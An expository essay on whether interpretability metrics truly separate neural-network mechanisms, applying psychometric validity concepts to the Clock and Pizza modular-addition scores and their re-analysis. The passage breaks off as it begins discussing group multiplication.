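# Testing Whether Interpretability Metrics Separate Real Mechanisms

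## What it means for a metric to separate mechanisms

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that examines the insides of neural networks to learn how they compute their outputs. Two networks can reach the same answers in different ways. Researchers have devised scores meant to detect such differences, such as whether a network adds by one algorithm or another, whether an image classifier relies on shape or texture, or whether a language model's written reasoning influences its answer. A network's *mechanism* is the internal computation that produces its output. A *mechanism class* consists of networks that perform the same task in the same way, and a *mechanism-separating metric* is a score that researchers use to assign networks to such classes.

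Such a score is hard to check because the mechanism is usually unknown beforehand. Psychologists have long had the same problem with tests of intelligence and anxiety, and much of the vocabulary for dealing with it comes from them.

### Two programs that add

Two computer programs can each add any two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The first looks up the answer in a table of all 10,000 sums. The second stores only the 100 sums of two single digits, which it uses to add the units, carry a one if necessary, and then add the tens. Both programs give the same answer for every input, so no test of their answers can tell them apart.

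A tester who cannot see the code might time the programs instead. Reading one table entry takes a single step and adding by columns takes several, so the table should be faster. Suppose that on one computer the table takes 2 microseconds and the calculation takes 5. The tester decides to classify any program that takes less than 4 microseconds as a table and any slower one as a calculation. On a second computer that is three times slower, the table takes 6 microseconds, so this rule misclassifies it as a calculation.

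| Program | Faster computer | Slower computer |
|---|---|---|
| Stored table | 2 microseconds | 6 microseconds |
| Calculation | 5 microseconds | 15 microseconds |

If the table runs on the slower computer and the calculation on the faster one, the stopwatch accurately measures 6 for the table and 5 for the calculation. The rule then classifies both programs as calculations, and ranking them by time puts them in the wrong order. Calculating takes 2.5 times as long as looking up on the same computer, so the ranking reverses whenever the table's computer is more than 2.5 times slower than the other.

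The *construct* is the property that a score should measure but that the tester cannot observe directly, in this case whether the computer uses a table or a calculation. A *nuisance variable* is any other property that can change the score, such as the computer's speed. In neural networks, the usual candidates are accuracy, architecture and width, meaning the number of units in a layer. Model size is another. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines attempts to extract general capabilities from language models' benchmark scores using statistical models that psychologists developed for human abilities. Those statistical models have no term for the size of the test-taker, which does not dominate people's scores but does dominate language models' scores. As a result, the extracted "capabilities" were often little more than proxies for the number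 of parameters.

### Looking inside a network

Anyone could settle the matter for the two programs by reading their source code. A researcher with a neural network's file can likewise read every number in it, but the numbers are unlabeled, so researchers rely on a handful of indirect tools.

As a network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*, which later layers take as input. These are intermediate results, like the carried one in the calculating program. A *probe* is a small model that researchers train to read some property from the activations, such as whether a sum needs a carry. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), therefore classes ordinary probing as correlational evidence.

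*Ablation* tests whether a model uses a component. The researcher replaces the component's activation with zero, its mean or its value on another input, and sees what changes in the output. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes such interventions as tests of whether an internal variable is necessary, sufficient or causally relevant for a behaviour "on a specified distribution". The distribution matters because a component that makes no difference to small sums might be indispensable for large ones.

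A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a behaviour. Its *faithfulness* is how well it preserves the full network's output when researchers ablate everything outside it. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second model trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers hope each direction will correspond to something a person can name, but Barez and colleagues warn that many of the directions it finds may be illusory or play no causal part.

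A metric for separating mechanisms could be the accuracy of a probe, the damage an ablation does, or the overlap between two circuits. Each of these can also vary between networks for reasons other than mechanism. For example, a probe may do better on a wide network merely because it has more activations to read from.

### Three claims in one sorting

A report that some metric separates two mechanisms usually contains three claims, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

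The most modest claim is that the scores differ between the groups. To support it, a researcher needs several members of each group, repeated measurements, and a gap between the groups that is large compared with the scatter within each one. The tester with the mismatched computers could easily meet this standard, since the difference between six microseconds and five held up across repeated runs.

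Showing that the difference comes from the mechanism takes more evidence. The tester needs a comparison in which the mechanism changes and the computer does not, which is a comparison within a column of the table above (2 against 5, or 6 against 15). Each row fixes the mechanism and changes the computer, so a metric that responded only to mechanism would have the same value across a row. Response time goes from 2 to 6, so the tester has to hold the computer constant or correct for it before drawing any conclusion.

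Even intervening on a network can fail to separate mechanisms. *Position* (2026), a paper on the assumptions behind causal claims in interpretability, lists common validation metrics with the assumptions each leaves untested. One is the effect size in activation patching, where researchers replace an activation with one from a different input and typically report how much the output changes. The effect can flow through dormant or parallel pathways, so a large effect is weak evidence that the network ordinarily uses the proposed pathway.

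Another claim is that the mechanisms form distinct classes rather than a continuum. Table lookup and calculation seem clearly separate only because the numbers are small. For numbers of up to four digits, a program could store the sums of single digits (100 entries, four steps), the sums of two-digit blocks (10,000 entries, two steps) or every sum (100 million entries, one step). The second of these designs combines lookup and calculation about equally. Even the "calculating" program in the original pair contains a small table. A program could also store the most common sums and calculate the rest, with the stored share anywhere from none to all.

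A tester who timed only programs at the two extremes would find two groups even if other programs fell between them. To show that the classes are distinct, the tester must time many programs that were not picked for being typical, and check whether the middle of the range is empty. A cut-off is not evidence of distinct classes, because it divides any spread of scores in two. Two clumps of scores are not enough either, because running the programs on two kinds of computer would also produce two clumps. The same question of whether the classes are distinct arises for networks trained on modular addition, for which researchers have described two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza.

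*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) set out how psychologists can validate a test when they have no trusted measure to compare it with. It gives amnesia as an example of an attribute that a person either has or lacks, and cheerfulness as an example of one that comes in degrees. Similarly, a metric could accurately measure how much a program relies on stored answers even if "table" and "calculation" are only convenient labels for a difference of degree.

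### Checks from psychological testing

*Reliability* is how closely a score repeats when someone measures the same thing again. If the table program takes 2 microseconds on one run and 9 on the next because the computer was busy with something else, we can learn little from its time. A reliable score can still be wrong, as when the slower computer returns 6 every time. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, put reliability and validity on one scale. Reliability is agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by methods as similar as possible, while validity is shown by agreement between methods as different as possible.

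Agreement between different kinds of measurement is called *convergent validity*. Instead of timing the two programs, the tester could corrupt one stored number in each and count the wrong answers. In the table program, one bad entry spoils one sum out of 10,000. In the calculating program, suppose the stored value of 7 + 5 is wrong. The 100 sums with those digits in the units column fail, and so do the 100 sums with those digits in the tens column. The sum 77 + 55 belongs to both sets, so the total is 199. The difference between 1 error and 199 doesn't depend on the computer's speed. If error counts and response times sort a collection of programs the same way, the sorting becomes much more credible, whereas agreement between two stopwatches would add almost no credibility.

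*Discriminant validity* is evidence that a score is distinct from measures of other constructs and of nuisance variables. Campbell and Fiske point out that a test can fail by correlating too highly with something it was supposed to differ from. Cronbach and Meehl show how to estimate this roughly. If a test of creativity correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge, and creativity by definition has nothing to do with knowledge, then at least 16 per cent (.40 squared) of the creativity test's reliable variance is irrelevant to creativity. If the same test correlates .60 with a laboratory task that does require some creativity, then 36 per cent (.60 squared) is a tentative lower bound on the relevant share, which would therefore lie between 36 and 84 per cent. Similarly, if response time correlated .80 with the slowness of the computer, in a collection where slowness and mechanism were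 unrelated, 64 per cent of the variance in response time would be attributable to the computer.

The measuring procedure can also affect the scores. Variation from this source is called *method variance*. Campbell and Fiske trace the idea to the "halo effects" that E. L. Thorndike noticed in 1920 in ratings of teachers, where intelligence and quality of voice correlated at .63, which seemed far too high for two such different things. Researchers studying laboratory animals had a similar problem with "apparatus factors", which usually outweighed the psychological processes they were trying to study. If the tester's stopwatch also counts the time a program takes to print its answer, then programs that print slowly will look like calculators, and they will look slow on any other task that the tester times the same way.

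The slower computer is a nuisance variable if each program comes installed on its own machine, because the speed is then part of the thing under test. If the tester supplies the machines, the speed is method variance. Campbell and Fiske similarly concede that what counts as trait and what counts as method depends on the tester's intent. To separate the two, they proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix, a table of correlations among several constructs, each measured by several methods.

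*Known-groups validation* tests whether a score separates groups already known to differ in the construct it is meant to measure. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of Thurstone and Chave, who validated a scale of attitudes toward the church by showing that church members and people who did not attend scored differently. If the groups had scored the same, the scale's validity would have been in serious doubt. But Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between scores and group membership, and regarded too close a match as a bad sign, because churchgoing is not the same as the attitude.

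The standard can be stricter for programs, because the tester can write both a table program and a calculating program and know which mechanism each one uses. For a table detector, the table program is a *positive control*, a case known to have the mechanism, which the metric should report. The calculating program is a *negative control*, a case known to lack the mechanism, so the metric should not report it. Known groups still mislead if they differ in some other way. If all the table programs ran on old computers, response time would look like a failure as a metric, and if all the calculating programs did, it would look better than it is.

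### Two accounts of validity

These checks leave open what it would mean for the metric to be right. Cronbach and Meehl address this with a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect a construct to other constructs and to things one can observe. A score gains meaning as the network's predictions are confirmed. Their example is a test that might measure proneness to anxiety. It correlates .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam, .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. If the test measured academic ambition instead, it should also correlate with social class and vocational aims, but it hardly does. No single correlation is enough to establish what the test measures. Because a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct,'" the process has no natural end.

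For the programs, the web would include the predictions that tables answer sooner, that sums with a carry slow down a calculation but not a table, that tables take up more memory, and that a corrupted entry does much less damage in a table than in a calculation. When a prediction fails, Cronbach and Meehl say the fault may lie in the test, the theory or the experiment. If tables turned out slower, response time might be a poor measure, the theory might be wrong, or the tester might have mixed up the computers. On many real computers, fetching a number from main memory takes longer than adding two numbers, so the assumption that a lookup is quick needs checking.

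*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposes that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. On this view, correlations with other attributes may be useful clues, but they do not make a test valid. Validation research should instead study the processes by which the attribute affects the score.

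To see the difference, suppose that in a collection of programs, every table happens to be on a fast computer and every calculation on a slow one, and that the tester's score is the computer's clock speed. The score sorts the programs perfectly. But replacing a table with a calculation would not change the clock speed, so on the causal account the score does not measure the mechanism. Borsboom and colleagues reach this conclusion by asking whether changing the mechanism would change the score, while a follower of Cronbach and Meehl would probably reach it after enough failed predictions.

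Researchers can test that question directly in neural networks by copying a network, altering one component and running both copies on identical inputs. In the example, the tester can replace the table in the slower computer's program with the column-by-column routine, change nothing else and time it again. If the time rises from 6 to 15 microseconds, the change of mechanism caused the rise. Psychologists can seldom run a test that comes close to this. One of the closest examples in Cronbach and Meehl is Porteus's finding that patients did worse on his maze test after brain operations but no worse on conventional verbal tests. Porteus took this as a sign that the maze was the better measure of planfulness, but a brain operation changes many things besides planfulness.

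*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) makes the strongest case against using the causal account for AI. Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's account for language models because the causal account requires that the attribute exist, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning or morality as an internal attribute rather than merely behave as if it did. In Freiesleben's view, mechanistic interpretability does not yet solve this problem, since its successes mostly concern narrow behaviours such as addition. This seems right for broad capabilities, but the objection is much weaker for mechanism classes, because those constructs are themselves narrow. Whether a network adds by one procedure or another is a question about its internals, and Freiesleben grants that results of this kind may give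 partial support to a realist reading.

The causal account still needs supplementing. Response time measured on a mix of computers satisfies it because the mechanism causes some of the variation. The definition doesn't limit how much variation the computers can add, so discriminant checks have to set that limit.

Editing can also mislead. Barez and colleagues note that an analysis may find one genuine causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour. They also say that interventions are complicated by the "hydra effect", in which other components compensate for an ablated one. For example, an adding program might use its table whenever it can and calculate answers only when the table is missing. Deleting the table would leave every answer correct, which would look like proof that the program never used it. However, the response time would rise from 2 microseconds to 5.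 A tester would notice this if they had worked out beforehand how using a table should affect speed as well as answers.

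## Modular addition: the Clock and Pizza metrics

Neural networks can also learn to add, and researchers disagree about whether they do it in one way or two. The usual task is *modular addition*, in which the count returns to 0 when it reaches a fixed number p, like hours on a clock. When p is 12, 10 + 4 is 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that small networks learned when trained on this task with p = 59, and proposes two scores for sorting networks by algorithm. In 2025 a second group studied many more networks, along with two of the original ones, and concluded that the supposedly different networks work in essentially the same way.

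The original networks were small *transformers*, the type of network behind language models. They learn an *embedding* for each number, which is a list of values that represents it. An *attention* step mixes the embeddings of the two inputs in proportions that can depend on the inputs, and a layer of neurons processes the mixture. The network then gives each of the 59 possible answers a score, or *logit*, and chooses the answer with the highest one. The two main examples were Model B, which had ordinary attention, and Model A, in which the attention proportions were replaced by a constant so that both inputs always had equal weight.

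### Two ways to add on a circle

Both algorithms begin by placing the numbers at equal intervals around a circle. The embedding of a is the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k, called the *frequency*, sets how far around the circle each step from a to a + 1 goes. With p = 12 and k = 1, w is 30 degrees, the same as the spacing between hours on a clock face.

The *Clock* algorithm adds the two angles. Ten o'clock is at 300 degrees and four o'clock is at 120, which makes 420, or 60 after a full turn, and 60 degrees is two o'clock. A network that works with coordinates has to multiply them to do this, because cos(wa + wb) equals cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb. Attention can supply the multiplication. The logit of each candidate answer c is then

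cos(w(a + b − c)),

which is 1 for the right answer and lower for the others. Nanda and colleagues had already reported this algorithm in a network much like Model B.

The *Pizza* algorithm uses the midpoint between the two points. The midpoint of 4 and 4 is at the 4, and the midpoint of 2 and 6 is halfway between the centre and the 4. Both pairs add up to 8. So do 10 and 10 (20 is 8 on a clock), and their midpoint is at the 10, directly opposite the 4. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to find which line the midpoint is on, like finding the slice of pizza that a piece of pepperoni belongs to.

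The line lies at half the angle of the sum, so the network still has to double an angle. It can do this without multiplying its inputs, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and ordinary neurons can easily produce absolute values. The resulting logit is the Clock's multiplied by an extra factor:

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. On the 12-hour clock, it affects the logits of the right answer and the answer next to it as follows.

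| Sum | a − b | Clock: right answer, neighbour | Pizza: right answer, neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 + 4 = 8 | 0 | 1, 0.87 | 1, 0.87 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 | 3 | 1, 0.87 | 0.71, 0.61 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 6 | 1, 0.87 | 0, 0 |

The Pizza fails completely in the last row. Ten and four are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the circle. The centre is also the midpoint of 5 and 11, which add up to 4, so the midpoint does not determine the right answer.

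No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite on a circle, but nearly opposite pairs get weak logits. Networks compensate by using several circles with different frequencies, because two numbers far apart on one circle may be close together on another. Model A got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4 per cent with three.

Zhong and colleagues also prove that the factor cos(w(a − b)/2) appears whenever a network combines the coordinates of the two embeddings linearly and treats a and b alike. They therefore define the Pizza by this pattern in the logits, so the name covers a family of circuits that, roughly, add the embeddings first and do everything else afterwards.

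### What the scores should be in theory

*Gradient symmetricity* compares a network's sensitivity to its two inputs. The gradient of a logit with respect to an embedding is the direction in which a small shift of the embedding raises the logit fastest. For a given a, b and c, the researcher finds this direction for the embeddings of a and b, then takes the cosine of the angle between the two directions. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The score is the average cosine over many choices of a, b and c. The original experiments used 100 random choices.

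A network that uses only the sum of the two embeddings must score 1, because shifting either one changes the sum equally. For an ideal Clock, the logit written in coordinates is

(cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb) cos wc + (cos wa sin wb + sin wa cos wb) sin wc.

Differentiating with respect to the coordinates of a, which are cos wa and sin wa, gives an arrow at the angle w(c − b). The arrow for b is at the angle w(c − a). The angle between the two arrows is w(a − b), so their similarity is cos(w(a − b)). On the 12-hour clock, this is 1 when a and b are equal, 0 when they differ by 3 and −1 when they differ by 6. The positive and negative values cancel over all pairs, so the ideal Clock has a mean symmetricity of exactly 0. Extra circles do not change this, because their cosines also average to 0.

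*Distance irrelevance* uses only the logits of the correct answers. The researcher groups all pairs of inputs by their difference a − b, finds the standard deviation of the correct logits within each group, averages these standard deviations, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. In an ideal Pizza the correct logit is |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, which is the same for every pair in a group, so the score is 0.

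In an ideal Clock, every correct logit is 1, so nothing varies within the groups or overall, and the score is 0/0, which is undefined. A real Clock network gets a score only because it departs from the ideal. Suppose its correct logits vary between 99.9 and 100.1, and this variation depends entirely on a − b. The network would score 0, like a perfect Pizza, because dividing by the overall spread removes the size of the variation from the score. If the variation were the same size but random, the network would score close to 1. Distance irrelevance therefore measures how a network's imperfections are distributed, at least at the Clock end of the scale.

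| | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal Pizza | 100% | 0 |
| Model A | 99.37% | 0.17 |
| Model B | 33.36% | 0.85 |
| Ideal Clock | 0% | undefined |

At most 97 per cent of the variance in Model A's correct logits depends on a − b, compared with at most 28 per cent for Model B. Each limit is one minus the square of the model's distance irrelevance.

Model A is very close to an ideal Pizza on both scores. Model B is less close to an ideal Clock, since its symmetricity is a third of the way from the ideal Clock's to the ideal Pizza's. The small sample cannot explain this gap. With 100 random triples, an ideal Clock's score would have a standard error of at most about 7 percentage points, and Model B's score is nearly five standard errors above 0.

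### How the original study tested its scores

Zhong and colleagues based both scores on patterns they noticed in Models A and B, so the difference between those two networks cannot be used to confirm the scores.

They also trained many networks with *attention rates* from 0 (constant attention, as in Model A) to 1 (ordinary attention, as in Model B), widths from 32 to 512, and one to four layers. Among one-layer networks, those with low attention rates mostly scored like Pizzas, and those with high rates mostly scored like Clocks. The change was fairly sharp and happened at higher attention rates in wider networks.

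The experimenters knew only each network's attention rate and were trying to find out which algorithm it used, so this only resembles known-groups validation. A score that responded to attention itself would have produced much the same results. This is a serious concern for gradient symmetricity, because constant attention adds the two embeddings together, which pushes the score towards 1 whatever the network does next. The score can still differ from 1 because one of the embeddings also has a separate path around the attention step.

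After several tries, a further experiment produced a network of width 1024 with ordinary attention that was a Pizza by both scores, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a symmetricity of 0.995. This is good evidence that the scores do more than detect the attention setting. A second experiment was less favourable to the scores. A simple network without attention, which received the two embeddings side by side instead of summed, usually had a very high distance irrelevance, like a Clock, even though it had no attention to do the Clock's multiplication. Its logits resembled a Clock's but were not the same, and what it was doing was left for later work.

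The cut-offs are also hard to justify. Zhong and colleagues divided Clocks from Pizzas at a symmetricity of 98 per cent and a distance irrelevance of 0.6. Elsewhere they say that distance irrelevance typically ranges from 0 to 0.4 for Pizzas and from 0.4 to 1 for Clocks. A network with a distance irrelevance of 0.5 is therefore in the typical range for Clocks, but the cut-off classes it as a Pizza. They had no network with a known algorithm that they could use to set either cut-off.

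The main plots leave out most of the networks. They include only those with circular embeddings, as judged by a score called *circularity*. This score measures how close each of the embeddings' first four principal components (the directions in which they vary most) is to a wave of a single frequency. Of the one-layer networks, 34.31 per cent passed, and of the deeper ones, between 6 and 12 per cent. So even if the metrics separate Clocks from Pizzas perfectly in these plots, they do so for only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task. The plot that includes the rejected one-layer networks is noisier.

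The evidence that Model A is a Pizza is much stronger than the evidence for the cut-offs. In *circle isolation*, the researchers kept only two principal components of the embeddings, which left a single circle, and ran the rest of the network unchanged. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the Pizza formula predicts, while Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. They then compared all 205,379 of Model A's logits with each formula. For the three main circles, the Pizza formula explained 99.18, 99.18 and 99.28 per cent of the variance, compared with 75.41, 75.62 and 75.38 per cent for the Clock formula.

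The wrong formula explains as much as 75 per cent because the two formulas share a factor. The Clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81 per cent, of the variance in an ideal Pizza's logits. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figure of 0.81 from synthetic logits, both for a Clock fitted to a Pizza and for a Pizza fitted to a Clock. A fit of 75 or 80 per cent therefore doesn't indicate that a formula is nearly right. The Pizza formula's 99 per cent fit identifies Model A as a Pizza.

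### The same neurons in both kinds of network

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, approached the question through individual neurons. In the first layer of neurons, they found, the total input to a typical neuron is close to the sum of two waves of the same frequency, whatever the architecture:

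cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + ψ).

They call this a *simple neuron*. The *phases* φ and ψ determine which values of a and b excite the neuron most. To test the description, they replaced the neurons' inputs with fitted waves, and in most of the training settings they tried, the networks still got every sum right. The description is therefore good enough for correct answers, but Clocks and Pizzas both give correct answers, so the test can't show whether the replacement preserved the difference between them. Recomputing distance irrelevance after the replacement would be more informative.

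They also propose that all these networks share an abstract algorithm, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem implies that the remainders on division by 7 and by 13 identify any number from 0 to 90. For example, 10 is the only number in that range with remainder 3 on division by 7 and remainder 10 on division by 13. Similarly, each frequency in a network narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and several frequencies together pick out one. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, according to a partly heuristic argument. One choice of parameters gives about four frequencies for p = 59.

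Sharing an abstract algorithm doesn't by itself make Clocks and Pizzas the same. McCracken and colleagues accept that the two could be very different circuits for one algorithm, just as programmers can implement the same search procedure with different data structures. Any two networks that add are alike if the description is abstract enough, so whether Clocks and Pizzas belong to one mechanism class depends on the level of detail. Zhong's scores were meant to detect a difference at a finer level than the abstract algorithm.

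Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, make the stronger claim that the two kinds of network have equivalent internal representations. Their argument turns on the phases. If a neuron's two phases are equal, its input can be rewritten as

(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The brackets contain the coordinates of the sum of the two embeddings. A group of such neurons depends on the inputs only through those two coordinates, whatever the neurons' individual phases. When the group's joint activity is plotted for all pairs of inputs, the points fill a *disc*, which is the first step of the Pizza. If the difference between the two phases varies from neuron to neuron, the group depends on all four coordinates separately, and the points form a *torus*, the surface of a doughnut. In a Clock, the neurons would receive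 the angle of a + b and the points would form a circle, which simple neurons cannot produce.

The phases also suggest why distance irrelevance varies. The input to a simple neuron is equal to

2 cos((w(a − b) + φ − ψ)/2) cos((w(a + b) + φ + ψ)/2).

When the phases are equal, the first cosine is the Pizza's factor, and the neuron responds weakly to opposite numbers. If ψ is instead 90 degrees more than φ on the 12-hour clock, the factor is largest when a − b is 3 and zero when it is 9. If a network's neurons have many different offsets between φ and ψ, no value of a − b makes all the neurons respond weakly, so the network's correct logits can be fairly even without any Clock-like multiplication. This would explain the high distance irrelevance of the network that received its embeddings side by side.

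### Testing the disc

The strongest evidence against the original sorting comes from Models A and B themselves. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded both and examined the first-layer neurons belonging to one frequency in each. In both, two principal components explained more than 99 per cent of the variance, and the points filled a disc. A circle would also need only two components, but its points would leave the middle empty. Model B, which had been the standard example of a Clock, therefore looks like a Pizza at this stage of its computation.

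A larger comparison used trained networks of four designs. Two were transformers, one with constant attention and one with ordinary attention. The other two had no attention. MLP-Add passes the sum of the two embeddings to the neurons, and MLP-Concat passes the two embeddings side by side.

One of their tests used *Betti numbers*, which count the connected pieces, loops and enclosed hollows of a shape. A disc has the numbers 1, 0, 0, a circle 1, 1, 0 and a torus 1, 2, 1. In 100 networks of each design at each depth from one to three layers, the first layer usually had the Betti numbers of a disc for MLP-Add and both transformers, and of a torus for MLP-Concat. This counts against the Clock, which predicts a circle. However, the software has trouble detecting small holes, and the researchers attribute some apparent discs in the logits to this. Any filled-in blob of points also has the same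 Betti numbers as a disc.

Another test measured the phases in 703 one-layer networks of each design. For each neuron, the researchers recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most, which lies on the line a = b if the phases are equal. They compared the designs using *maximum mean discrepancy*, a measure of how different two distributions are. It is 0 for identical distributions and at most about 1.41 in the version they used. They also compared the designs on Zhong's two scores.

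| Designs compared | Phases | Distance irrelevance | Gradient symmetricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and ordinary attention | 0.034 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| MLP-Add and constant attention | 0.097 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| MLP-Add and ordinary attention | 0.124 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Concat | 0.199 | 1.23 | 1.35 |
| Ordinary attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 1.10 | 1.24 |
| MLP-Add and MLP-Concat | 0.289 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

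The two transformers have very similar phases, and the four designs can be ordered by how closely their phases align. MLP-Add's phases are fully aligned, the constant-attention transformer comes next, the ordinary-attention transformer is slightly less aligned, and MLP-Concat is the least aligned. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues interpret the original scores as measuring position along this range. They also point out that neither score always distinguishes the two transformers.

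The gradient symmetricity distance between the transformers is 0.78, more than half the maximum, and the table in the original paper labels it a "very strong difference". This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the transformers are very close to each other under all metrics.

### Problems with the re-analysis

The paper also contradicts itself about MLP-Add. A heading in the main text says that MLP-Add and both transformers are nearly the same, but an appendix concludes that the transformers are "far from vector addition", which is what MLP-Add does. Part of the conflict probably comes from the measure. Every MLP-Add network has a symmetricity of exactly 1 by construction, so even a slight departure from 1 can produce a large discrepancy. The researchers also set the measure's scale separately for each pair of designs in the phase comparison, and presumably did so for the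 other scores too. If so, the numbers in the table aren't directly comparable, and 0.78 doesn't mean a difference 23 times as large as 0.034. This might also explain why constant attention is farther from MLP-Add than ordinary attention is on both of Zhong's scores, although the text says it is closer.

The phase comparison is also limited because it pools neurons from hundreds of networks. A minority of ordinary-attention networks with badly misaligned phases could form a distinct class and still barely affect the pooled distribution. Showing that there are no distinct classes would require a score for each network, and ordinary-attention networks vary widely on Zhong's scores.

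The theorem behind the disc and the torus applies only to simple neurons, which cannot add angles, so it excludes the Clock by assumption. The case against the Clock therefore depends on how well real neurons fit that assumption, and most fit it well. But the appendix reports that some first-layer neurons in networks with ordinary attention also contain a second-order term that depends on a + b, the kind of term a Clock would need. The researchers interpret this as attention acting as a weak source of nonlinearity, but it could also be described as a small Clock component.

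The theorem also makes the disc and the torus seem more distinct than they are. It gives a disc when the phases match exactly and a torus otherwise, so phases that differ by a hundredth of a degree give a torus. No trained transformer will have exactly matching phases, and the discs in the experiments are approximate. The theorem's statement mistakenly requires the pairs of phases to cover a region of positive area, but exactly matched phases lie on a line, which has no area. The proof seems to need only that the phases vary continuously, so this should be easy to fix.

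Some of the reported figures are inconsistent. The distance between the two transformers is 0.0237 in the caption to the phase plots but 0.0338 in the table. Both values are small and lead to the same conclusion. One appendix lists 1024 neurons per layer for every model, while another lists 512 for the networks in the phase comparison.

The differences in training matter more. The ordinary-attention networks were trained with three times the learning rate of the constant-attention ones and 25 times the weight decay (a penalty that keeps a network's weights small), so the two groups differed in more than attention. Neither group followed the original recipe, which used much stronger weight decay and processed the whole training set at every step. McCracken and colleagues found that going from small batches to the full set changed the distribution of embedding values, but they saw no other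 significant change in what the networks learned. The original recipe may still produce more Clock-like networks than the new one.

Model B is still not fully understood. If it only added its embeddings, its symmetricity would be near 100 per cent, but it is 33 per cent. The re-analysis looked at one frequency in the first layer of neurons. The network's other frequencies, and the path that carries the output of attention straight to the logits, could contain some Clock-like computation.

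Gradient symmetricity may also respond to differences that have no effect on any answer. Every embedding on the circle lies 1 unit from the centre. If a network added a multiple of (squared distance of a's embedding from the centre − 1) to one of its logits, the added term would be 0 for every real input, but it would still change the gradient for a's embedding, and therefore the score. A low symmetricity shows that a network would respond differently to shifts in its two embeddings, but not that it multiplies them.

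### Two classes or a matter of degree

The evidence refutes the claim that constant and ordinary attention lead to two disjoint algorithms, with Model B a pure example of one. Model B's first layer contains a disc, and large samples of both kinds of transformer have almost the same distribution of phases. Zhong and colleagues had allowed for hybrids, in which some circles work like a Clock and others like a Pizza. They also saw a Pizza-like pattern early in the training of a network with ordinary attention, which gradually disappeared. This is easier to understand if the difference is one of degree.

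The difference that remains is one of degree. Networks with ordinary attention have less closely aligned phases on average, and their correct logits depend less on the distance between the inputs. Distance irrelevance seems to be a usable, if indirect, measure of this difference, though the number and choice of frequencies also affect the score. Calling a network a "Clock" because it scores above 0.6 goes well beyond this evidence.

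McCracken and colleagues say they can also explain the non-circular embeddings that Zhong's filter was meant to remove. When consecutive principal components come from different frequencies, plotting them against each other produces a looping curve instead of a circle. This explains the strange plots but can't fully explain why the networks were rejected, because circularity is measured on each component separately and two pure waves of different frequencies would pass. A network would fail if its components were blends of several frequencies. Principal component analysis can create such blends when two frequencies are about equally strong, so some of the rejected networks may be ordinary.

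Researchers still use the scores. Sager and colleagues trained networks with p = 31 under various learning rules to find out whether they all learned the same algorithm. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 for every rule, which they took as evidence against the Pizza. They also ran a better test, which showed that the Pizza's pattern is clearly absent from these networks. Adding the Pizza's terms to a fit that already contained the Clock's raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for synthetic Pizza logits (positive control) and 0.001 for noise (negative control).

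The networks may not be Clocks in Zhong's sense. They receive the two numbers through separate sets of weights, much as MLP-Concat does, so one might expect a torus, which would also give a high distance irrelevance. A single cut-off classifies every network that isn't a Pizza as a Clock, even if it uses a representation nobody had identified when the cut-off was chosen.

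## Group multiplication: one fit score, three proposed algorithms

Modular addition is a special case of *group multiplication*, a task that has produced a similar dispute. In 2023 and 2024, three teams trained small networks of nearly identical design to combine permutations, and each described a different algorithm. The first team's evidence included a formula that explained 85 per cent of the variance in one network's outputs, but the second team's account predicts nearly the same fit.

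### Permutations, matrices and cosets

A *group* is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. The rule must be associative, one member must leave every member unchanged when combined with it, and each member must have an inverse that undoes it. The hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of rearranging five cards in a row, called *permutations*, form a group called S5, where combining two permutations means doing one after the other. Order matters in S5, unlike in addition. For example, swapping the first two of the cards ABC and then the last two gives BCA, but swapping the last two first gives CAB.

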